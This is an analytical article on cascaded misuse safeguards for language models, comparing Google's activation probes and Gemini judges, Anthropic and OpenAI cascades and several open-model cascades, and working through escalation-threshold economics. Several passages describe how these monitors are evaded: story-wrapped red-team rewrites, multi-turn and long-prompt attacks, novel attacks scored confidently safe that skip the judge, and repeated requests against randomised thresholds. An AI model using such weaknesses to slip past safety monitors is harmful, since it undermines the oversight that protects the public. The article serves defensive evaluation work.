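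The choice of weights decides who wins. The researchers first gave misses a weight of 1. They changed it to 5 because the resulting classifiers missed too many attacks, and they published both sets of results:

| | Error with misses weighted 5 | Error with misses weighted 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 1.32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 0.94% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% | 0.88% |

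The order reverses completely between the two columns. The judges' verdicts are the same in both, but the researchers reset the probe's threshold for each weighting. When misses have a weight of 1, the probe flags 2.01% of short harmless security questions, compared with 6.71% under the other weighting, and misses 69.61% of the attacks in an automated red-teaming set, compared with 42.46%. The paper says in places that its best probes outperform all the language models, but this is true only in the right-hand column.

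The nine error rates that the paper lists for each classifier don't fully account for these totals. Combined with the stated weights, they give 3.1% for Flash instead of 2.04%, so the totals presumably include test data that the paper doesn't list separately. The listed rates rank the three classifiers in the same order as the totals when misses have a weight of 5. If that weight is 1, Pro still beats Flash, but the probe comes narrowly last.

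### What the cascade gained

Kramár and colleagues choose thresholds by starting with a system that sends every prompt to the judge, then shifting prompts to the probe step by step. The probe can allow the lowest-scoring prompts or block the highest-scoring ones, and each step expands whichever group adds the least error per judge call avoided. Sometimes a step reduces the error because the probe correctly classifies a prompt that the judge gets wrong.

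The best result with Flash came when the judge decided about 8% of prompts. The cascade's error was then lower than that of either the probe or Flash alone, and sending Flash more than that made the result worse. The gain depends on Flash getting the right 8%. If it had judged a random 8%, the expected error would have been

0.92 × 2.64% + 0.08 × 2.04% = 2.59%

which is hardly better than the probe alone. The two also have different weaknesses. The probe missed 2.41% of attacks disguised with publicly known jailbreaks, compared with 8.74% for Flash, while Flash was much better at multi-turn attacks.

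The savings are large, but the paper's figures for them don't fully agree. An appendix lists the escalation rate at this same best setting as about 3%, not 8%. According to the introduction, a cascade with Flash can beat Flash alone at roughly 1/50 of the cost. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model, so nearly all of the cascade's cost comes from the judge. If prompts cost about the same to judge, escalating 8% of them would cost about 1/12 as much as running Flash on everything, and 1/50 of the cost would mean escalating about 2%. The 1/50 figure probably comes from a cheaper setting that still did slightly better than Flash.

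The size of the advantage is uncertain. The researchers warn that most of the error bars overlap, so readers should be cautious about the apparent order of the methods. The bars also measure different things. A probe's bars show how much the result might change if the researchers trained another 100 versions from different random starting points and again picked the best, while a judge's bars show the uncertainty from testing on a limited number of prompts.

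Some of the test sets were small. All the published false positive rates for harmless security conversations are multiples of 1/61, which suggests that the test set had only 61 such conversations, so each one changes the rate by 1.6 percentage points. The researchers also plotted the cascade's results by varying the thresholds on the test data. They don't consider this a problem, because they varied only one parameter, but picking the lowest point on such a curve tends to make the cascade look slightly better than it is.

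So it is doubtful that the cascade beats Flash. It is much safer to conclude that the cascade roughly matches Flash at a small fraction of the cost, which would be reason enough for a developer to use it.

### Why the larger judge did no better

Flash was the better judge at every level of cost. Pro is more capable and more expensive, and the comparison favoured it by excluding the cost of the reasoning it does before answering. If a safeguard's quality simply followed the capability of its judge, as the parity argument might suggest, Pro would have outperformed Flash.

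| | Flash-Lite | Flash | Pro | Selected probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short attacks missed | 11.37% | 8.58% | 16.01% | 8.58% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 27.41% | 13.51% | 20.85% | 26.25% |
| Automated red-team attacks missed | 41.76% | 20.65% | 33.87% | 42.46% |
| Short harmless security questions flagged | 25.50% | 14.09% | 6.71% | 6.71% |
| Harmless security conversations flagged | 14.75% | 19.67% | 13.11% | 11.48% |

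The gap is widest on the automated red-team attacks, for which the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each harmful request as part of a story. A rewritten request counted as a successful attack only if it got past the monitor and the model's answer was at least as harmful as one from a Gemini model without safety training. Out of 431 such prompts, Flash missed 89, Pro missed 146 (about a third, even though it had written them) and the probe missed 183.

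Pro also raised fewer false alarms than Flash, however. It flagged less than half as many of the short harmless security questions. This suggests that the two models may be equally good at telling attacks from harmless questions and just draw the line in different places. One can check this with a standard measure from signal detection,

d′ = z(1 − miss rate) + z(1 − false positive rate)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher d′ means a better separation between harmful and harmless prompts, wherever the classifier draws the line.

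On short prompts, d′ is 2.4 for Flash and 2.5 for Pro, and on multi-turn conversations it is 2.0 and 1.9. Pairing the red-team misses with the false alarms on short security questions gives 1.9 for both. These are rough figures from small test sets, but they are so close that Pro's extra misses seem to come from a more lenient standard rather than poorer understanding. If so, Flash has the lower error because the error measure weights misses on attacks more heavily than false alarms on security questions, and Pro has the lower error when misses count for less.

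This makes the finding less surprising, though it still conflicts with the expectation that a larger judge is safer. Pro cost more than Flash and separated the two groups no better. Capability did matter between Flash-Lite and Flash. Flash-Lite had a d′ of only 1.9 on short prompts and missed 55.41% of the long attacks, compared with 6.06% for Flash. Perhaps Flash is already capable enough to understand nearly all of these prompts, and the remaining errors come from unclear cases and wrong labels. The researchers also set Pro's reasoning to the minimum the interface allows and gave all three judges the same prompt. More reasoning or a stricter prompt for Pro might have changed the result.

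Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks* introduces nine tasks that involve analysing a model's written reasoning. On data unlike the training examples, probes and simple word-frequency statistics often did better than prompted language models. But the tasks are ones where a GPT-5.2 monitor falls short, so the results aren't evidence of how often these methods do better in general. Kramár and colleagues also cite research in which probes defended better than language models against attacks written in cipher. That fits the parity argument quite well, provided the guarded model can read the cipher.

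Anthropic has newer evidence that capability does help. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which Claude assesses each conversation right after it responds. The model has already processed the conversation, so the assessment needs only a short added instruction and a few tokens of output. They report that the assessments improve as the models do. With Claude Fable 5, the system flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a 1% false positive rate.

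Those percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so an attack that both miss doesn't count as an error. The result is still a good reason not to generalise from Flash and Pro. The two studies differ in the models, prompts and kinds of misuse they cover, and Google compared only three judges from one generation.

### What Google deployed, and Gemini 4

Google has deployed probes against cyber misuse in the public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues say their findings directly informed this deployment. They don't say which probe design Google chose or whether the production system sends uncertain prompts to a judge, so the 8% escalation rate from their experiment may not apply to Gemini's actual traffic. They also concede that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attacks adapted to the defence.

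Google released Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September 2026, at first only to vetted cyber defenders in its Fairwind Program (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). According to passages quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google cannot rule out that the model without safeguards is approaching the level at which it could significantly help people carry out high-impact cyber attacks. Google says the same about severe harm from biological information.

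Wider access followed about two weeks later, along with a post on the model's safeguards, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). The Italian technology site Punto Informatico, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, describes three layers of real-time protection against jailbreaks. Google first analyses the request and the context of the conversation. Specific internal components then detect harmful inputs that look innocent. Finally, continuous monitoring of the model's reasoning can stop a conversation that becomes a problem. The probe study did not cover this last layer, which can act after the model has begun to work on an answer.

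The "internal components" are probably activation probes. In thezvi's summary of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the safeguards that run while the model is in use include "introspection probes", and the Google team that put probes into production Gemini was called Gemini Introspection. The summary also lists prompted and fine-tuned classifiers, fixed pattern-matching rules and monitors of the model's reasoning, so Google still appears to combine probes with language-model classifiers. But the summary doesn't explain how a prompt gets from one classifier to the next, and thezvi complains that Google keeps the details vague to protect trade secrets.

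## Cascades built from open models

Outsiders can't check how Google or Anthropic routes a prompt, but researchers have also built cascades from models that anyone can download. Four papers give enough detail to compare. In their main experiments, 2% to 62% of test items reach the stage that uses the most compute, and at the high end of that range, a cascade saves very little. All four measure detection on fixed text datasets, without live traffic or attackers who could adapt to the cascade.

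### A probe in front of a language model

The cascade in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* uses a probe on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, as its first stage and a language-model monitor as its second. It looks for high-stakes conversations, such as those about medical or investment advice, where the model's answer could have serious consequences. Most people who have these conversations mean no harm, so a flag is a reason to review the conversation more closely rather than refuse to answer.

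The researchers trained the probe on synthetic text from GPT-4o, which generated situations and then user messages for each one in different tones, lengths and languages. The researchers discarded ambiguous messages and those that a simple word-counting classifier could sort by giveaway words such as "trivial". They tested the probe on six existing datasets, mostly written by people, covering medicine, mental health, tool use and red-teaming.

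The probe transferred fairly well to this more realistic text. It ranked conversations about as well as fine-tuned language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the target setting to the training data improved the probe considerably.

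The tests were probably easier than real use. GPT-4o both wrote the training data and labelled the tests, so the scores partly measure agreement with GPT-4o, though the researchers' manual checks mostly confirmed its labels. The researchers also dropped ambiguous conversations from the tests, and a cascade most needs its judge for those.

The researchers rank all conversations by probe score and escalate a fixed share around the median to the judge. They then average the probe's and judge's scores for those conversations. For a given amount of compute, this did better than either classifier alone, even with a 1-billion-parameter judge that performed worse than the probe when each was used alone. Like the averaging in Anthropic's production system, this method benefits from combining two classifiers that make different mistakes.

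Uncertain cases are likely to fall near the median here only because half of each test set is high-stakes. If 1% of real conversations were high-stakes, a rule that escalated the 10% nearest the median would send the judge those between the 45th and 55th percentiles, almost all of them low-stakes. Most high-stakes conversations would rank near the top and never reach the judge. A developer would have to move the band up to the scores where the two classes overlap.

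The paper's headline saving of about a million-fold applies to the probe alone. A cascade that sends 10% of conversations to the judge can achieve at most a tenfold saving.

### A cascade made only of probes

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, leave out the language-model judge. Their cascade is a single probe that can do more or less work on a prompt. It averages the guarded model's activations over all tokens into one list of numbers, z, and computes

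score = w₀ + w · z + Σ λᵣ (uᵣ · z)² + Σ μᵣ (vᵣ · z)³ + …

where w₀, w, λ, u, μ and v are learned. The first two terms are an ordinary linear probe, which can only add up separate pieces of evidence. The squared term can also respond to combinations, so two features that are harmless separately can count as harmful together. Each later term captures combinations of more features.

The probe computes one term at a time. After each term, it converts the running score into a probability of harm and stops if that probability is at most τ or at least 1 − τ. With τ at 0.1, a linear score of −3 gives a probability of about 5%, so the probe stops. A linear score of −1 gives 27%, so the probe computes the squared term. If that term adds 2.5, the probability rises to 82%, which is still between 10% and 90%, so the probe computes the cubic term too.

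This works only if every shortened version is a usable classifier, so Oldfield and colleagues train the linear probe first, freeze it, train the squared term on top, freeze that, and so on.

The tests used WildGuardMix, a public set with about 1,700 test prompts, and four open models of up to 30 billion parameters. For some models and categories of harm, longer versions of the polynomial were up to 10% more accurate than a linear probe. The cascade performed about as well as the full polynomial, but on average it used only slightly more parameters per prompt than the linear probe.

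This saving is small in absolute terms because the full polynomial already takes very little compute. With illustrative figures of 64 learned directions and activations of 5,000 numbers, the squared term would need about 320,000 multiplications per prompt, while the guarded model needs billions per token.

The extra terms also can't recover information lost in the average. Averaging over tokens made Google's linear probe miss 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, and here every stage starts from the same average. A language-model judge would at least read the text itself. Oldfield and colleagues see the two approaches as complementary and suggest a judge could serve as the last stage.

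### A first stage that is confidently wrong

*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* describes GuardChain, a system that screens prompts for attacks in up to three stages. A pattern filter runs first. Then LightGBM, a set of decision trees that runs on a CPU, scores the prompt by how often certain words and character sequences occur in it. If the score is between 0.35 and 0.65, the prompt goes to Mamba-130M, a small neural network that runs on a GPU.

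The researchers collected about 43,500 prompts from nine public sources. In the familiar test, training and test prompts came from the same nine sources. In the unfamiliar test, the researchers trained LightGBM on four sources and tested it on 3,196 malicious and 100 harmless prompts from the other five.

| | F1, familiar | F1, unfamiliar | Unfamiliar attacks caught | Unfamiliar harmless prompts flagged |
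| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LightGBM alone | 0.968 | 0.412 | 26% | 3 of 100 |
| Mamba alone | 0.960 | 0.981 | 97.5% | 42 of 100 |
| GuardChain | 0.911 | 0.573 | 40% | 7 of 100 |

On familiar prompts, only 1.9% reached Mamba, but GuardChain did worse than either of its classifiers alone. The pattern filter is the likely cause. It decided about 18% of prompts by itself, and F1 was already down to 0.909 in a test with only the filter and LightGBM. If false alarms caused the whole drop, the filter wrongly blocked about 400 of the 2,756 harmless prompts.

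The unfamiliar test is more worrying for cascades in general. LightGBM gives almost no weight to words it hasn't seen in training, so a new kind of attack often gets a low score instead of an uncertain one. GuardChain then allows it without passing it to Mamba. The researchers say this happened to 2,307 attacks, or 72%. But Mamba caught 397 of those, so it must have received them, and at most 1,910 attacks, or 60%, can have skipped it.

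A program that flagged every prompt in this test would have an F1 of 0.985, because 97% of the prompts are malicious. Mamba's F1 was 0.981, and it flagged 42% of the harmless prompts. It separated malicious from harmless prompts better than the cascade did, with a d′ of about 2.2 against 1.2, though 100 harmless prompts are too few for a precise comparison.

Mamba may also have had an advantage from training on prompts in the five "unfamiliar" sources, since the researchers used one trained version of it for all their tests. Training on those sources made a large difference for a fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, which scored 0.795 on this test after training on the other four sources and 0.997 after training on a mixture of all nine.

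The paper's results on obfuscated text, which has invisible characters and digits in place of letters, are harder to trust. LightGBM alone scores 0.948 on this text in the main results and 0.35 in an appendix. Perhaps the higher figure comes from a version trained on obfuscated examples, but the researchers don't explain the difference.

GuardChain's cost estimate for unfamiliar prompts needs a correction too. LightGBM costs $2.77 per million prompts and Mamba $6.80. The researchers put the cascade at $3.58 with 20.3% of prompts escalated, which is what one gets by charging each prompt only for the stage that decided it. But the escalated prompts have already been through LightGBM, so the cost is

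2.77 + 0.203 × 6.80 = $4.15

and the saving over running Mamba on everything is a factor of 1.6 instead of 1.9. GuardChain is also slower than Mamba alone, at 43 milliseconds per prompt against 24, because LightGBM takes longer on its processor than Mamba does on a graphics chip.

### A small encoder and seventeen languages

The cascade in *GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) has the opposite problem, because its first stage escalates very often. That stage is an encoder with 147 million parameters, a model that labels a text in one pass without generating words. It can find personal data such as names and addresses in the same pass. The judge is YuFeng-XGuard, an open safety model with 8 billion parameters.

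The researchers tested the pair on PolyGuard, a collection of prompts and responses in 17 languages. The encoder keeps the decision if its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise passes the text to the judge. These are the F1 scores for detecting unsafe text:

| | Prompts sent to judge | F1 on prompts | Responses sent to judge | F1 on responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encoder alone | 0% | 66.2 | 0% | 49.1 |
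| Cascade, threshold 0.95 | 43% | 77.4 | 35% | 65.0 |
| Cascade, threshold 0.99 | 62% | 81.1 | 58% | 70.2 |
| Judge alone | 100% | 85.8 | 100% | 79.2 |

Unlike Anthropic's and Google's cascades, this one never matches its judge. At the lower threshold, it sends 43% of prompts to the judge and closes 57% of the gap between the encoder and the judge. Sending a random 43% would close roughly 43% of the gap, so selecting prompts by the encoder's confidence is only modestly better than selecting them at random. At the higher threshold, the cascade still trails the judge by 4.7 points on prompts, and the entire shortfall comes from prompts on which the encoder was at least 99% confident.

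Language is probably a large part of the trouble. The encoder builds on a network that supports more than 100 languages, but its safety training was mostly in English and Russian. Its score falls sharply between Aegis 2.0, a safety test in English, and PolyGuard, while the judge's hardly changes:

| Model | Parameters | F1 on Aegis 2.0 prompts | F1 on PolyGuard prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
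| GLiNER Guard encoder | 147 million | 80.2 | 66.2 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 81.5 | 74.7 |
| NemotronGuard V2 | 8 billion | 86.3 | 57.5 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 8 billion | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | 82.2 | 82.9 |

Size alone doesn't explain this pattern, since NemotronGuard is as large as YuFeng-XGuard and falls by 29 points. Language may not explain all of the encoder's 14-point drop either. The encoder was trained on the training portion of Aegis 2.0, so the Aegis 2.0 test data resembled its training data in other ways too.

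A language gap in a cascade's first stage is worse than the average score suggests. If the encoder understands Swahili poorly, it may be unsure about Swahili text and send it to the judge, which costs money. It may also confidently call the text safe, and then the judge never sees it, even if the judge understands Swahili. A developer who serves many countries should therefore measure the first stage's recall separately for each language.

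Responses are harder for the encoder to classify than prompts. It was trained on texts of at most 384 tokens, and chatbot answers are often longer. Minko and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and see the cascade as the remedy. A better encoder would help too. Their 209-million-parameter version scores 71.7 on prompts and 58.9 on responses without a judge. Its improvement over the smaller encoder is about half or more of what the smaller encoder gains from the judge at the 0.95 threshold.

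### Why it escalates about half of the test

Anthropic's production cascade escalates about 5.5% of traffic, and in Kramár and colleagues' best result with Flash, the judge decided about 8% of prompts. The rates differ partly because Anthropic measured real traffic, which is nearly all harmless, while a safety test contains far more harmful and borderline text.

This can account for a very large difference. Take a one-sided first stage that escalates 95% of harmful exchanges and 5% of harmless ones. On a test set that is half harmful, it escalates

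0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 5% = 50%

and on traffic with one harmful exchange in 10,000, the same classifier at the same threshold escalates 5%. GLiNER Guard's rate on real traffic could thus be far below 43%. Since the model is public, anyone with a sample of ordinary conversations could find out.

The breadth of the task also matters. Anthropic's cascade screens for help with a few kinds of weapon, and a question about a recipe or a spreadsheet is clearly unrelated. A general safety classifier has to cover hate, violence, sexual content, crime and much more, and each category has borderline cases on which even people disagree, so more ordinary conversations come close to being borderline in at least one category.

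Anthropic's cascades escalate suspicious content, while GLiNER Guard escalates content that it classifies with low confidence. Its confidence threshold is 0.99, so it presumably sends the judge everything with an estimated probability of harm between 1% and 99%, including text it scores as 98% likely to be safe.

On real traffic, nearly all of these escalations come from the lower end of the band, where the first stage gives a text a low probability of being harmful. Under a symmetric rule, a developer who blocks only texts that the encoder rates at least 99% likely to be harmful must also escalate every text rated between 1% and 99%. Google's cascade also escalates uncertain cases, but it avoids this problem by setting the two thresholds separately.

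In an extreme case, GuardChain escalated 99.5% of a test of toxic comments. LightGBM worked best on this test with a cut-off of 0.15 instead of 0.5. GuardChain escalates scores within 0.15 of the cut-off, so it escalated every score from 0 to 0.30, where most harmless comments lie. On jailbreaks, the same margin had escalated 1.9%.

Under either rule, an attack that the first stage doesn't recognise at all gets a low score and never reaches the judge.

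### What is left of the saving

Even if the encoder were free, sending 43% of prompts to the judge would cut the cost by a factor of only 2.3, compared with 18 at an escalation rate of 5.5%. The encoder isn't free, and how much it costs depends on the measure. On a single request, it takes 0.020 seconds on an A100 graphics processor and the judge takes 0.051, so the encoder costs 39% as much as the judge. By number of parameters, it costs about 2% as much. Putting both ratios into the cost formula gives the cascade's cost as a share of running the judge on everything:

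| | Escalation rate | Cost by processing time | Cost by parameter count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts, threshold 0.95 | 43% | 82% | 45% |
| Prompts, threshold 0.99 | 62% | 101% | 64% |
| Responses, threshold 0.95 | 35% | 74% | 37% |
| Responses, threshold 0.99 | 58% | 97% | 60% |

The stricter cascade takes slightly more processing time on prompts than the judge alone and is less accurate, so by this measure there would be no reason to use it. A cascade takes longer than the judge alone once its escalation rate passes 61%. The true saving on a busy server is probably between the two columns, because small models gain a lot from processing many requests together. Minko and colleagues reached 193 requests per second that way, compared with 51 one at a time, but they don't report the same measurement for the judge.

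If the cascade escalated 5% of real traffic, it would use 44% as much compute as the judge alone when measured by processing time, and 7% when measured by parameter count. The encoder would then account for most of the processing time, as the small first-stage model did in Anthropic's first cascade, so escalating even less would save very little time.

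## How escalation thresholds trade cost against missed harm

A cascade that escalates half of its traffic saves little, and one that escalates almost nothing relies on its weakest classifier for nearly every decision. To set the escalation threshold between these extremes, the developer has to decide how much more to spend on the judge to catch one more harmful case.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A service handles 10 million exchanges a day, and 100 of them are harmful. The judge costs one cent per exchange and catches 90% of the harmful exchanges it reads. The developer can set the first stage to flag 1%, 5% or 15% of traffic, with a recall of 90%, 97% or 99%, respectively. The example ignores the cost of the first stage, which is small and the same at all three settings.

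| Share of traffic judged | First-stage recall | Judge's cost per day | Harmful exchanges caught | Price of each additional catch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 90% | $1,000 | 81 | $12 |
| 5% | 97% | $5,000 | 87.3 | about $635 |
| 15% | 99% | $15,000 | 89.1 | about $5,560 |
| 100% | (no first stage) | $100,000 | 90 | about $94,400 |

The last column divides the extra cost of each row by its extra catches, compared with the row above. For example, going from 5% to 15% costs $10,000 more and catches 1.8 more harmful exchanges.

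The developer could get 89.1 catches for $15,000. Judging everything raises that to 90 but costs $100,000, so the extra 0.9 catches cost $85,000. The average of about $1,100 per catch is misleading because it sounds cheap for stopping someone from getting help with a weapon, but doesn't show how much those extra catches cost.

At the 15% setting, the first stage misses one harmful exchange a day and the judge wrongly clears 9.9, so lowering the threshold further could help very little, while a better judge would help much more. If a new judge caught 95% of the harm it read and cost two cents per exchange, the cascade at the 5% setting would catch 92 harmful exchanges a day for $10,000. That is more than the old judge would catch by reading everything.

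### When an exchange is worth escalating

The same reasoning works for a single exchange. Let p be the probability that an exchange with a given first-stage score is harmful, r the chance that the judge catches it if it is, and H the cost of the harm if nobody does. Escalating the exchange then prevents an expected p × r × H of harm. It costs c, the price of running the judge, and it may also lead the judge to refuse a harmless user. If the judge does this to a share a of harmless exchanges and each wrong refusal costs R, the developer should escalate when

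p × r × H > c + (1 − p) × a × R

The harm rates in the example show why the price climbs so steeply:

| First-stage score | Exchanges | Harmful | Harm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top 1% | 100,000 | 90 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Next 4% | 400,000 | 7 | 1 in 57,000 |
| Next 10% | 1,000,000 | 2 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Bottom 85% | 8,500,000 | 1 | 1 in 8.5 million |

In the second row, the judge reads 57,000 exchanges for every harmful one among them, which costs about $570. Since it misses a tenth of the harmful exchanges, each catch costs $635. These figures are averages over a band of scores. A catch costs less near the top of the band and more near the bottom, so the best threshold will often lie between two of the three settings.

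Wrong refusals can cost as much as the judge's compute. If the judge wrongly refuses 1% of harmless exchanges and each refusal costs $1 in lost goodwill, that adds an expected cent per exchange and doubles every price in the example. Moving from 5% to 15% escalation would then add about 10,000 wrong refusals a day for 1.8 more catches. This estimate of wrong refusals is probably too high, because a judge is less likely to make mistakes on exchanges that look plainly harmless to the first stage.

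Even if the judge were free, running it on every exchange wouldn't always make sense. With c at zero and the same refusal costs, escalating the bottom 85% is worthwhile only if a missed exchange does more than about $94,400 of harm. This also helps explain how Anthropic's cascades could beat their own judge, and why Google's did worse when it sent Flash more than about 8% of prompts.

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this rule for when all errors count equally. A cascade should pass an input on when the second classifier's chance of being right exceeds the first's by more than the cost of running the second. Below the escalation threshold, the first stage treats an exchange as harmless and is right with probability 1 − p. The judge is right with probability p × r + (1 − p)(1 − a). The difference is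 p × r − (1 − p) × a, and weighting the two terms by H and R gives the rule above.

A threshold on the first-stage score is the best possible rule only if the score ranks exchanges in the same order as this difference does. That holds if the judge is equally reliable on all exchanges. Jitkrittum and colleagues identify cases where a threshold is not the best rule, two of which could plausibly arise in a safeguard. First, the judge may be a specialist. If it catches 90% of harmful requests in English and 30% of those in Swahili, escalating a Swahili request is worth only a third as much as escalating an English one with the same probability of harm. The better solution is to use a judge that reads Swahili. Second, the labels may be noisy, as they are for borderline content on which experts disagree. Such cases get uncertain first-stage scores, so a rule based on uncertainty escalates them,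 but the judge can't resolve them either.

The ideal rule depends on how well the judge would do, which isn't known before the judge runs. Jitkrittum and colleagues therefore trained a small extra model to predict this, much as *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* does for safety monitors, and found that it improved on simple confidence thresholds in those cases.

### A budget is also a price

Many developers would rather set a budget than put a dollar value on harm, but the two approaches can lead to the same decisions. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, every cap on the escalation rate has a matching fixed penalty per escalation, and minimising errors with either one produces the same decisions.

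The likelihood ratio of a score is how much more common that score is among harmful exchanges than among harmless ones. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, from the 1930s, the test that catches the most true cases within a limit on its false alarm rate flags the cases with the highest likelihood ratios and stops when it reaches the limit. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, a cap on false alarms is almost the same as a cap on escalations.

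In the example, the top band contains 90% of harmful exchanges and 1% of harmless ones, so its likelihood ratio is 90. The ratios for the other bands are 1.75, 0.2 and about 0.012. Multiplying each by the overall harm rate of 1 in 100,000 gives almost exactly the harm rates in the table.

A developer who budgets $5,000 a day has therefore unintentionally put a dollar value on catching harm. Choosing a 5% escalation rate over 1% makes sense only if a catch is worth at least $635, and choosing it over 15% makes sense only if a catch is worth less than $5,560. Both amounts double if wrong refusals are included. The budget is too small if the developer would be embarrassed to defend that range in public.

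By the same multiplication, a single threshold is wrong when the rate of harm varies between accounts or over time. For an account with a history of suspicious requests, the harm rate before looking at the message might be 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. Each catch then costs a hundredth as much, or about $56 even in the third band. This is a good argument for OpenAI's practice of using an account's history to decide when to check more closely. Similarly, if a new jailbreak spreads online and harmful traffic rises tenfold, the threshold should be lower until that traffic subsides.

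### Chow's reject option

The idea of letting a classifier decline difficult cases goes back at least to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which derives the best rule for when to decline. Suppose an error carries a loss of 1 and declining carries a loss of k. If an item belongs to the first of two classes with probability p, the better guess is wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller, and the system should decline when that probability is greater than k. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the rule in terms of p. The system answers when p is below k or above 1 − k and abstains in between. With k at 0.2, it abstains when p is between 0.2 and 0.8.

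Chow's result also explains the diminishing returns in the example. The best rule rejects the most doubtful items first, so each further rejection prevents less error than the one before. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes the same pattern, with rejection reducing error most at the start and less as the desired error falls.

A two-sided cascade has the same form, with the judge taking the items that the first stage declines. The costs are far from symmetrical, however, because a missed weapons request is much worse than a wrong refusal. The escalation rule above gives the lower threshold. For the upper one, the developer compares blocking an exchange outright with sending it to the judge. Blocking is better when

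(1 − p) × (1 − a) × R < c + p × (1 − r) × H

The left side is the expected benefit of having the judge clear a harmless user. The right side is the judge's cost plus the expected harm from clearing a dangerous one.

With the same costs as before and $5,000 of harm per missed exchange, the cascade should escalate exchanges whose probability of harm is between about 1 in 225,000 and 1 in 510, and block everything above that. It would block even a user who is 99.8% likely to be innocent, because the calculation treats a miss as 5,000 times as bad as a refusal and assumes that the judge misses 10% of harm regardless of the first-stage score. In practice, Anthropic's approach of averaging both scores is gentler, since a high first-stage score counts against the user but doesn't decide the outcome alone.

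These probabilities also differ greatly from the scores a classifier reports. A classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples gives a score of 0.5 when the likelihood ratio is 1, but on this traffic the real probability of harm at that score is 1 in 100,000. The band from 1 in 225,000 to 1 in 510 corresponds to scores from about 0.31 to 0.995. The open-model cascades that escalate a symmetrical band around the middle of the score range are therefore using Chow's rule with costs and a harm rate that don't fit a safeguard.

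*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, which they never are. To handle such errors, *Multiple Reject Thresholds* proposes a separate threshold for each class, which improved results on remote-sensing images. A safeguard could similarly have a separate threshold for each language or type of harm, chosen from measured results instead of reported probabilities.

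The first stage only has to put each exchange on the correct side of the threshold, so it doesn't matter whether it rates an obvious attack at 90% or 99%. But when harm is this rare, the threshold falls among exchanges that are nearly all harmless, and the first stage has to separate those with a 1 in 57,000 chance of harm from those with a 1 in 500,000 chance.

### Randomising between two thresholds

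A developer's budget may fall between the costs of two tested thresholds. With $3,000 a day in the example, the developer could flip a coin for each exchange and apply the 1% setting on heads and the 5% setting on tails. The average cost would be $3,000 a day, and the average number of catches would be 84.15, halfway between 81 and 87.3. With a biased coin, the developer could reach any other point on the straight line between the two settings.

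If the first stage ranks exchanges well, a fixed threshold that flags 3% of traffic should catch more harmful exchanges than the coin flip, because it flags the most suspicious exchanges in the band. Randomising is useful when the ranking is poor in places. If a fixed 3% threshold caught only 83 harmful exchanges, the coin flip would catch more while flagging the same number of exchanges. Randomising also helps when the first stage gives only a few distinct scores, as a word filter does, because no threshold can split exchanges that share a score.

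In an appendix, Kramár and colleagues plot cost against error for Google's cascade. Each pair of thresholds gives one point, and choosing randomly between two pairs gives the points on the line between them. The lower edge of the resulting shape is the best trade-off that thresholds and randomisation can achieve. More elaborate methods could do better, for example by training the cheap classifier to be uncertain in the right places, but a developer can apply thresholds to a finished probe without retraining it.

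A developer who only wants the lowest error does not need to randomise between two policies. The error of the mixture lies between their two errors, so at least one of the policies is as good as the mixture. Randomising is useful only for hitting a particular budget.

Randomness also makes a safeguard easier to attack. Kramár and colleagues cite work on attackers who exploit it by repeating a request until they get a favourable result. With the coin flip above, a harmful request that scores between the two thresholds skips the judge half the time, so someone who sends it five times has a 97% chance of avoiding the judge at least once. Flipping the coin once per account instead of once per exchange would prevent this for attackers with only one account. It would be simpler to use a fixed threshold and accept spending slightly more or less than planned.

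### How developers set their thresholds

None of the published systems sets its threshold by pricing harm in dollars. The developers fix some quantity they can measure and let the others follow:

| Developer and component | What the developer fixes | Data used |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, topic filter | Recall of at least 95% on biology | Text resembling production traffic, with synthetic labels |
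| Anthropic, first stage of the first cascade | Flags the "vast majority" of attacks | Internal red-teaming |
| Anthropic, judge of the first cascade | Flags 0.1% of conversations when run alone | WildChat |
| Google, probe | Lowest weighted error | Separate sets of attacks and harmless prompts |

A recall floor like OpenAI's is easy to explain and discourages developers from saving money by missing more, but it doesn't account for cost. In the example, a floor of 95% leads to the 5% setting. A floor of 98% would triple the cost for 1.8 more catches, and the developer couldn't use the method to decide whether that was worthwhile. OpenAI's floor also applies to biology as a whole, so it doesn't guarantee the same recall on harmful content.

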